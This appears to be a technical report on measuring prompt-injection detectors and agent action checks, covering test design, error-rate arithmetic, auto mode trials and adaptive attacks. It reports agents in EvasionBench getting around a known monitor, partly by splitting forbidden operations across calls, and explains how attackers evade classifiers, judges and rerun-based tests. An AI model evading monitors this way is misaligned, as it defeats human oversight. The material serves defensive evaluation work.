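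Harmless cases should come in two sets. A sample of ordinary traffic, in its natural mix, gives the false-positive rate that users will experience. A set of hard cases, such as the NotInject sentences, which contain suspicious words, tests whether the detector can distinguish attacks from harmless text that resembles them, but the false-positive rate on this set doesn't predict how often users will be interrupted.

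The test should also reproduce the conditions in which the detector will work. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a high false-positive rate for a monitor that flags 60 requests a minute as suspicious. The test program sent about 250 samples a second. The monitor worked as designed, but the result does not predict its false-positive rate on normal traffic.

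Developers tend to adjust a detector until it does well on the cases they have, so they need some cases that they never use for tuning. Jing and colleagues set aside 40 of their 200 inputs to check that the software ran properly, and even on those 40 they did not choose prompts by accuracy.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers often train an injection detector on several pooled public datasets and test it on examples held back from the same pool. The test examples are new to the detector, but it has trained on others with the same format and style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this inflates the results.

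Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections hidden in emails, code, tables and tool results. The detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin divided the pooled examples into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the parts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained the probe on every dataset except one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset in turn, after merging two that were nearly the same:

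$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\ D_i)$$

Here $D_i$ is the missing dataset and $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the probe trained on the others.

The probe's AUROC on activations from Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left datasets out. The chance that the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

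The change was much larger for some datasets. The one closest to the mail assistant's work consists of harmless emails from the company Enron. The probe flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when it had trained on others from the same collection, and 17.4% when it had not. The two figures come from different samples, but a developer who relied on the first would expect 8 false alarms per 1,000 emails and might get 174.

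The results also depended on the underlying model. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks in tool results, the same method caught 98.9% of the injections when it used Llama's activations and none when it used those of Qwen 3.5 2B, a much smaller model.

### Features that identify the dataset

Six of Fomin's datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a probe could classify many prompts correctly just by identifying which dataset they came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to predict the source dataset from a prompt's activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% by chance.

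To look for such shortcuts in the detector, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. Fomin then compared the weight $w_j$ that the detector gave to feature $j$ after training on all the data with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after training without dataset $i$:

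$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means the feature remains useful whichever dataset is left out. Fomin classed features with $r_j$ below 0.5 as shortcuts, which included 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%). One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. Six of the 14 fired at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless text, so comparing firing rates alone would not have exposed them as shortcuts.

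The 28% figure depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.3 gives 14%, and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 56%. On Gemma 3 27B, the share at a cut-off of 0.5 was 44%.

Removing all 14 of these features changed the average AUROC by only 0.001, because other features made up for them. Fomin does not claim that the 14 caused the drop in performance. Seven attempts to close the gap, including reweighting the data and removing the directions in the activations that identify datasets, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The practical remedy is probably to test on text from the intended deployment, since nobody has yet found a way to fix the problem through training.

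Leaving out a dataset does not guarantee a fair test if other datasets contain near-copies of it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 injections on real websites and servers, 95% of them from just 54 templates. A random split would put copies of the same template in both the training and the test data, so a developer should group examples by template and by website before splitting them. This tests the detector on unfamiliar data, but not against an attacker who revises the attack to evade it.

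### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

To get a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a developer can run the detector on 10,000 harmless calls from the deployment, sort the scores and set the threshold so that 40 calls exceed it. The share of harmful cases below that threshold is the false-negative rate to report. Confirming the 0.4% requires a second sample of harmless calls, because the threshold was chosen to produce that rate on the first.

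Fomin's comparison with existing detectors shows how much this matters. At their normal settings, three of them caught between 7% and 37% of the indirect attacks in emails, code and tables:

| Detector | False-positive rate | Indirect attacks caught | Caught by Fomin's probe at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

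At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 66.7% of these attacks, far more than Prompt Guard 2, but it also flagged 6.8% of harmless text, compared with Prompt Guard's 0.4%. With its threshold set to match that 0.4% rate, the probe caught fewer indirect attacks than Prompt Guard, although the paper claims in its list of contributions that the probe leads at matched rates. The probe does clearly lead the other two detectors. Prompt Guard and Llama Guard could not be tested on tool results because their input formats have no place for a description of the tools.

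The wording of a language-model judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of detector. On a smaller test set, Llama 3.1 8B caught 11% of indirect attacks with a plain prompt and flagged 1.4% of harmless text. With a prompt that gave it the role of a security analyst, it caught 93% of attacks but flagged 18.9% of harmless text and 91.1% of one set of harmless emails. With three worked examples in the prompt, it caught 46% at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. A published detection rate for a language-model judge is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt and the false-positive rate.

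Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. The probe's best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A default of 0.5 set on one collection of prompts may be far too strict or too lenient for a particular user's mail.

### How much a small test can establish

Anthropic's figure of 17% is nine misses among 52 overeager actions. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

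$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 9/52$, it runs from about 9% to 30%.

A count of zero also has an upper bound. If an error has probability $r$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

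$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*CodeIPI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's test of coding agents, reports no false positives for any model, but it contains only 10 harmless samples. With so few, a single model's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%. With 10,000 harmless samples and no errors, the upper bound would be 0.03%. The Wilson formula gives 0.038% for the same result, so a report should state which method it used.

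These calculations treat the cases as independent, which they often are not. The 160 test inputs of Jing and colleagues come from 40 scenarios, each in four versions. If a checker gets one version of a scenario wrong, it may get others wrong for the same reason, and the real uncertainty is then closer to that of 40 cases than 160.

### False alarms over a whole session

As with the pieces of a long document, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ independent harmless checks, each with a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, is

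$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

At auto mode's measured false-positive rate of 0.4%, and assuming errors are independent, a session with 100 checks has a 33% chance of at least one false block, and a session with 500 checks has an 87% chance. The average number of false blocks per session would be 0.4 and 2, respectively. If false blocks cluster in certain projects, fewer sessions have any, but the affected ones have more.

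By the same formula, a developer who wants 95% of 100-check sessions to have no false blocks needs a false-block rate of about 0.05% per check. Supporting a claim that a detector achieves this rate would take roughly 5,800 independent harmless checks with no false blocks.

The same arithmetic applies to reports from a product's users. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial by the classifier, as evidence that auto mode is effective. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless checks each would include a denial even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous. Someone therefore has to check whether the blocks were correct before their number can count as evidence of detection.

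### Why most blocks can be wrong

Whether a block is likely to be right depends heavily on how common harmful actions are. Let $\pi$ be the share of actions that are harmful. The share of blocks that are correct, known as the precision, is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{(1-FNR)\,\pi}{(1-FNR)\,\pi + FPR\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies auto mode's published rates to a million actions. It assumes the classifier catches 83% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, however common harmful actions are.

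| | 1 action in 10,000 is harmful | 1 action in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 83 | 8,300 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 4,000 | 3,960 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 2% | 68% |

The miss rate is uncertain, but the precision in the first column would be about 2% if the classifier missed anywhere from 9% to 30% of harmful actions. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double that precision.

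Evidence on how common attacks are comes mostly from the web. In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2–3 billion pages a month. A search for typical injection phrases mostly found harmless text, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection, so Google had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. Attempts to steal data were few and unsophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no total, so this figure doesn't show how common they are.

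Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages from the same archive for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. Manual review confirmed 12,075 of these (43%) as injections. They were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. At that prevalence, if a scanner caught 97.5% of injections and flagged 1% of harmless pages, only about one flag in 1,300 would be correct.

A mail assistant may encounter injections at a very different rate. A keyword search misses injections with unusual wording, agents do not open web pages at random, and an attacker who wants one person's mailbox will write to that person. An injection also does not always lead to a harmful action. When Khodayari and colleagues gave real injections to 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The developer of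 a mail assistant needs an estimate based on the assistant's own traffic, including a review of some messages that the scanner passed.

### Deriving the threshold

A precision of 2% sounds useless, but a low precision can be acceptable if false blocks are cheap. Suppose that, given the evidence, an action has probability $p$ of being harmful. Let $c_{\text{block}}$ be the cost of blocking a harmless action and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of allowing a harmful one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{block}}$, and allowing has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

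$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{block}} < p\,c_{\text{miss}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{block}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a false block wastes one minute of the mail assistant user's time and a leaked mailbox is as bad for her as losing 1,000 minutes, the program should block any forwarding with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If wrongly archiving a message also wastes one minute, the threshold for archiving is 50%, so the two tools need different thresholds.

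By the same rule, when only 2% of blocks are correct, or 48 false blocks for every correct one, blocking is worthwhile if a miss does more than 48 times as much harm as a false block. In auto mode, a false block usually just makes the agent retry once, while a miss might let it delete a database. But false blocks can be harmful too. In a few runs of Rehberger's attack, auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down the malicious program.

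The rule needs a probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. Even a score that is accurate on a test set overstates the danger if attacks are more common there than in real use. If $\pi_0$ is the share of attacks in the test set and $\pi$ the share in deployment, a score $s$ converts to a probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Suppose a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of an attack on a test set that is half attacks. If only one item in 10,000 is an attack in deployment, the same score means a chance of about 1%. That is still ten times the threshold for forwarding mail, so the program should block. The conversion assumes that attacks look the same in deployment as in the test set, and that harmless items do too. Fomin's results suggest that this is often false.

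### Measuring the whole agent

A detector's error rates do not measure whether the agent completes the user's task. AgentDojo adds three measurements: the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, sets these out for the benchmark's 949 pairs of a user task and an attack. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. If it completed 60 of 100 tasks under attack and 10 attacks succeeded, it could have completed anywhere from 50 to 60 tasks without also carrying out the attack. Developers should report the number of tasks completed safely in this sense. They should also report each environment separately, because 560 of the 949 pairs come from one simulated office and dominate any overall average.

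A detector that stops attacks can also stop an agent from completing many legitimate tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an injection detector cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 61% to 32%. Repeating the user's prompt raised the share to 70%. Some of the failures are due to the benchmark. In one task, the agent has to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents, so the agent couldn't complete the payment under any defence. Such tasks need to be fixed or removed before failures are attributed to the detector.

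An agent can also look safe because it does little. *Render Before Reading* reports an attack success rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but in the transcripts the model often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers then used a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification. The test has to include legitimate payments to distinguish a mail assistant that rejects fraudulent payments from one that never pays anything.

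A comparison of two detectors should keep everything else about the agent the same. For systems outside Claude Code, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) changes only the approval step, undoes each blocked command and gives the agent the reason for the block. The study also runs Claude Code's auto mode, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Its auto mode results therefore describe Anthropic's rules and prompt with another company's model, not the product Anthropic's customers use.

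### When the scorer is wrong

Someone or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and large tests usually leave this to a program or a language model. If the scorer recognises a share $s$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures, a true attack success rate $a$ appears as

$$a_{\text{observed}} = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the scorer correctly counts nine of them but also counts 2% of the failures as successes. It will report about 29 successes, about two-thirds of them mistaken. The scorer's false positives matter more when successful attacks are rarer. A developer can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people check random samples of the attacks scored as successes and those scored as failures, then solve the equation for $a$.

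Scoring errors can also make a defence look more damaging to a model's performance than it is. *SecOPD* examined 46 mathematics problems that the original model had solved and the trained model had apparently got wrong. In 12 of them, the trained model's answer was correct, but the scoring program had failed to extract it or had rejected its format. In 20 others, the model had switched to an unrelated problem, which was a real fault. The audit covered only these apparent losses, so it could not find wrong answers that the program had accepted.

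Fixed tests also give wrong verdicts. *AuraForge* reviews 179 wrong verdicts from security tests, 136 from human-written tests and 43 from generated ones. Some tests failed secure code because of an unreliable run or because they required a function unrelated to security. Nine of the 14 generated checks that tested nothing came from a single code repository, so a developer should look at where errors occur as well as how many there are.

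The most serious scoring error is to let the detector help produce the labels it is scored against, as happened in the study of fragmented plans. Labels should come from people or from a scorer that does not share the detector's model and instructions.

### Auto mode's August 2026 trials

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and published several trials in support. In the study of 1,053 paid testers, 143 refused the dangerous command and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full table follows:

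| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance. But the trial measured only the share of dangerous commands caught, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The false-positive rate of 0.4% comes from a separate test that Anthropic published in March, before it changed the classifier's rules and gave it more information. The 89% and the 0.4% therefore don't describe the same system at the same setting. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier to catch than an overeager action that resembles the user's request. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that 11% of the commands would still have run.

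The table has a further use in deciding when to ask a person. Let $h$ be the share of harmful actions that the person refuses and $c_{\text{ask}}$ the cost of the interruption. If the person approves every harmless action, asking is better than allowing when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{h\,c_{\text{miss}}}$$

With $h$ at 13.6%, the risk has to be about seven times as high as for a perfect reviewer. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, testers refused six (5%). Asking tired users to approve commands the classifier has already allowed would therefore add little protection.

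In a separate analysis, Anthropic took real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates among all sessions would be 0.063% for manual and 0.072% for auto mode, making auto mode's rate the higher one. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different projects and habits. The model's grading errors add to the uncertainty, especially for an outcome this rare.

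For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If all 720 attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on a model's attack success rate is about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, the trial contains only 72 independent cases and the bound is about 4%. For a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of cases is

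$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, this gives 131 cases and a bound of about 2.3%. We cannot tell which value of $\rho$ is right from a trial with no successes. All three bounds apply to scenarios like those 72, not to every attack a user might meet.

Zero successes is also weak evidence that the classifier works. Without permission checks or added safeguards, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. At that rate, 720 attempts would all fail about half the time even if auto mode did nothing. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the trial measured how well those attacks carried over to newer models. Attacks designed for the newer models might have succeeded more often.

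An action check's effect is easier to measure on an agent that attacks can divert. In the same evaluation, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts in Codex's unrestricted mode and 5.83% in its Auto-review mode, a reduction of 69%. The roughly 42 attacks that still succeeded could have come from as few as five scenarios. To measure auto mode's classifier, Anthropic could run it with a model that attacks often divert, or test it directly on recorded harmful calls and harmless calls from the same tasks.

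## How detectors fail against adaptive attackers

A detector's published error rates usually come from attacks written before the test began, but a real attacker can rewrite a failed email and try again. Detectors that caught nearly every attack on a fixed list have missed most attacks once researchers revised each attack to get past them.

### What makes a test adaptive

In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack against a particular defence until it works or the budget runs out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop that most such attacks share. The attacker tries several texts on the defended system, scores the results and uses the most successful texts to write the next batch. The texts can come from a human, a language model that alters earlier attempts, or a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce attacks.

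*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works. An "iterative-adaptive" attacker queries the system repeatedly and learns from each response. A test can have one property without the other, so a claim that a detector survived adaptive attacks means little unless its developers say which kind they ran.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can access the model's internals, its output scores, or only its final output. In all three cases, they assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power and knows the defence's design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its design leaks.

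A stranger who emails a mail assistant receives no confidence score, but can often install the same product and practise on a private copy. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) models this case. Its attacker first studies the traffic between a locally run web agent and its language model, and then needs only an ordinary user's ability to post a comment. One representative search for a working attack took about 15 minutes.

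The number of attacks in a test also affects its result. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, attacked a chatbot that had secrets in its instructions. One defence repeated the security rules at the start and end of the prompt. In 25 rounds of ten attacks, its worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a test that stopped there would have rated it highly. By round 277, a single response scored 0.95.

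### Results against published detectors

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Six were detectors of kinds described earlier:

| Detector | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | Above 90% success |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | Above 90% success |
| Google's Model Armor | Above 90% success |
| PIGuard, the later name of Li and Liu's InjecGuard | 71% success |
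| MELON, which reruns the agent on a neutral task | 76% success, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| DataSentinel, which tests whether text displaces a hidden key | Bypassed in every case |

The DataSentinel paper had reported almost no misses, even on some adaptive attacks. The new attack still redirected the protected model, which performed the attacker's chosen task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

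For the four trained classifiers, the search received the detector's confidence score and verdict after each attempt, which is more than most outsiders would get. The search could also try many texts, so these rates do not give the chance that one email succeeds. The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because the benchmarks differed. In a competition with more than 500 participants, entrants with limited information still produced 123 successful injections against the classifiers at their strictest setting.

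In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector helps on a newer agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They trained a small classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, mostly on injections found on real websites, and used it to screen web pages for the agent. The test covered 1,024 tasks, and an attacking program could revise each injection up to 64 times.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
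|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Clean tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, yet it reduced eventual success by only about nine percentage points. Most of the attacker's gain came from revision, since eight independent attempts with a 4% chance each would succeed only

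$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^8 \approx 28\%$$

of the time, far below the 79% observed without a detector.

The choice of agent mattered more than the detector. Without the BrowseSafe-Guard detector, revised attacks succeeded on 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65.2% against GPT-5.5. For attacks that had to change something, such as a file or an account, the rate against Sonnet 5 was 7.9%. Measuring a detector's contribution therefore requires testing it with the agent it will protect.

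### Planted text that reads like ordinary business

Many of the texts that got past the classifiers in Nasr and colleagues' tests resembled the procedures and reminders common in real company documents. They did not look harmful or openly try to override the user. As with the polite request for copies of future invoices, the text alone does not show whether the instruction is legitimate. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such texts will make the classifier flag genuine requests too.

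Stronger language models face the same trade-off. On the HTML pages in BrowseSafe++, GPT-6 Astra's published accuracy implies that it detected 96.5% of the injections, but it flagged 14.3% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.0% of clean pages but detected about 80% of the injections.

Better training data can ease the trade-off. Chen and colleagues gave BrowseSafe-Guard pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, so it could not succeed by learning differences in topic or style. For an attacked page $x^+$ and its clean copy $x^-$, training minimises

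$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^+),1) + \mathrm{BCE}(f(x^-),0)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{softplus}\left(m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)\right)$$

where $f$ is the detector's score before conversion to a probability. The BCE terms (binary cross-entropy) penalise wrong labels on each page separately. The last term, whose weight is $\lambda$, penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores higher than its copy by a margin of about $m$. With only 0.8 billion parameters, BrowseSafe-Guard detected about 98% of the HTML injections and flagged 1.35% of clean pages.

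That result probably overstates how well every detector handles the subtlest attacks. The dataset drew its candidate pages from an older benchmark and from pages flagged by an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases. Three frontier models then voted twice each, and a page stayed only if at least four of the six votes were for injection. An instruction that sounded ordinary enough to fool those models would not be in the test.

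The best defence is an action check, because it tests whether the user authorised the action, however reasonable the supplier's email sounded. It can still miss a changed account number.

### Surroundings that hide the attack

Developers often test detectors on planted text alone, but an agent reads that text within a page full of menus, comments and legitimate instructions. Syros and colleagues compared the two conditions. They took 79 planted texts that had influenced web agents and inserted them into recorded page content, which gave 817 attacked examples. They also ran the detectors on 109 clean examples.

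| Detector | Planted text alone: detected | Full page: detected | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.5% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 31.6% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0% | 22.5% | 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 1.3% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| DataSentinel | 1.3% | 32.2% | 5.5% |
| ProtectAI's classifier, version 2 | 55.7% | 89.5% | 98.2% |

The Llama Guard models did much worse on full pages than on the bare text, perhaps because a few hostile sentences have little effect on the verdict about an otherwise harmless page. DataSentinel and the first Prompt Guard did better on full pages. The paper lists Prompt Guard 2 among the detectors that did better on the bare text, but its figures show the reverse. ProtectAI's high detection rate is useless here because the detector flagged clean pages even more often than attacked ones.

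Syros and colleagues optimised the planted texts against agents without detectors, then ran the detectors on the recordings without revising the texts. An attacker who also optimised them against the detectors should do at least as well. However, all 817 examples came from 31 page recordings, so the exact rates may not carry over to other websites.

The format of a page can also make an injection harder to detect. Chen and colleagues gave detectors the same pages as HTML, as simplified Markdown text and as an accessibility tree, the structured description that screen readers use. Every version contained the full injection. In Markdown, the detection rate fell by only 4.2 percentage points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for subtler types, such as attempts to change the agent's role or preferences.

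A developer should therefore scan exactly what the agent will read. Scanning several formats detects more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B detected 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three formats counted. But it also flagged 35% of clean pages when it scanned only the accessibility tree, so the combined rule would flag at least 35% of clean pages.

Detection also depends on the task a model is given. In the same study, 15 models first classified pages and then worked as agents on those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. A developer who relies on the agent to notice attacks as it works will lose much of the detection ability that the model shows when it only classifies.

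### Attacks that behave differently under test

MELON and DataSentinel both run a test on the untrusted text and assume that the text will affect the test in the same way as the real task. MELON's weakness follows from some simple probability. Suppose a planted text leads to the harmful call with probability $p$ under the user's real request and probability $q$ under the neutral one. If the runs are independent, the chance that the attack works and MELON misses it is

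$$p(1-q)$$

If the text works equally well in both runs, so that $q = p$, the attacker's chance of success with a single email can never exceed 25%. Ten independent attempts at 25% would still give a 94% chance of at least one success. An attacker can also look for texts with a high $p$ and a low $q$. Nasr and colleagues' search found such texts by chance, without knowledge of MELON, and reached a 76% success rate. With full knowledge, it found texts whose effect depended on which task the model had, and the rate rose to 95%.

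DataSentinel failed for a related reason. The successful attacks changed how the protected model interpreted its task without displacing the hidden key.

A developer can make the test harder to recognise by choosing a new neutral task each time and making it resemble real work. Running several neutral tasks would help catch attacks that escape a single test by chance. With $p = q = 0.5$, three independent tests would cut the chance of an undetected success from 25% to about 6%. Extra tests would do little against a text with $q$ near zero, and each one requires another model call. A neutral task too similar to the user's request would produce the same legitimate calls and cause false alarms. The test is therefore best used as one source of evidence alongside an action check that does not compare runs.

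### Judges that read the hostile text

A language model that screens messages for attacks can be misled by the attacks it reads. Of the defences Deep and colleagues tested under prolonged attack, the first to fail combined fixed patterns with a Gemini 2.5 Pro classifier that screened each incoming message. It reached near-complete disclosure in round 39, ten rounds before a defence that only added security rules to the prompt. Each defence faced only one campaign, so the order may be due to chance, but screening with a capable model did not prevent disclosure.

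The attacker can treat the judge and the agent as a single target and search for text that gets past both. A confidence score makes this easier because it shows which revisions are closer to succeeding. Judges that grade test results can be fooled in the same way, so Nasr and colleagues verified every successful attack by hand.

The most direct defence is to withhold the hostile text from the judge, as auto mode does with its action classifier. An input scan has to read the text, so the program should at least hide the scan's score from outsiders. An attacker may still affect even an isolated action check by influencing the words that the agent puts into a tool call.

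### Harm spread over several actions

A judge that reviews one call at a time can approve every step of an attack. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported that individually reasonable steps led Claude Code in auto mode to run harmful code in three or four of five runs, depending on the variant (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, blog post, 2026). The judge fails to detect the attack because the danger comes from the combination of steps, as when a forbidden task is split into permitted subtasks.

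The agent may do this without an attacker. The same post describes EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that each required an operation forbidden by a monitor the agents knew about. Counting the best of three tries, agents attempted to get around the monitor on up to 98% of tasks and succeeded on up to 88%. One of their tactics was to split an operation across several calls. These are the highest rates among the models tested, and the tasks gave the agents a reason to evade the monitor, so the rates do not measure how often agents evade monitors in ordinary work.

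Delegation can hide the combination of actions from the agent in charge. Syros and colleagues tested Agent-E, in which a planning model hands each step to a second model and receives only a report of whether it succeeded. With GPT-4o, an older model, attackers fully achieved one forbidden change in four of five runs, compared with two of five for an agent with a single reasoning loop. These samples are tiny, but the mechanism is plausible because the planner could not reject actions that the second model did not report.

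A session monitor with a full record of every agent's calls can catch some of these combinations. Others will look harmless until the last step, so the system has to limit the damage they can do. If a program runs in an isolated environment with no stored passwords and can contact only approved addresses, a malicious command that was approved has less to steal and fewer places to send it.

### Text planted to cause false alarms

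An attacker who wants to stop an agent can plant text that makes a detector or the model itself refuse to continue. The clearest measurements come from a defensive use of this technique, described in Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*. Tracebit, a company that sells decoy files and credentials, put a short text designed to trigger a model's safety guardrails into a decoy, then had AI agents attack a simulated company network.

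Across five models, the agents achieved at least one of their goals in 91% of runs without the planted text and 15% of runs with it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrative control in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. The test shows that a few planted sentences can halt a capable agent, but it measured the models' own guardrails, not a separate injection detector. The attacks were also harmful tasks, which may have made refusal more likely, and Tracebit has an interest in the result.

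Even an accurate detector can keep an agent from using a document it needs, such as a contract that contains a real injection. A model used as a detector may also refuse to classify its input. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to classify HTML pages, it refused for 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. If the program treats every refusal as a detected injection, the agent loses access to nearly one in five clean pages.

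The program should limit how much one flag can block. It can withhold the suspect passage, keep the rest of the document available and tell the user what is missing. The agent still reads the rest of the document, so this works only if later checks cover the actions that matter.

### Why the miss rates of stacked detectors do not multiply

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss only 1%. That is right only if their misses are independent. With miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between the misses, the share of attacks that pass both is

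$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, both miss 5.5% of attacks. Misses tend to be correlated because detectors are trained on similar examples and the same texts are hard for them to classify.

In the published BrowseSafe++ results, GPT-OSS 20B missed about 26% of attacks when it scanned pages as HTML, 38% as Markdown and 26% as the accessibility tree. All three scans missed 12.3% of attacks, almost five times the 2.6% expected if the misses were independent. The scans all used one model, so detectors with different designs may share fewer misses, but their developers would have to test them on the same attacks to find out.

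Agents also share weaknesses. In the adaptive test, Chen and colleagues developed attacks separately for each of seven agents. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, on 314 of the 1,024 tasks. On 284 of those tasks, the attacks developed for the other six agents all succeeded too.

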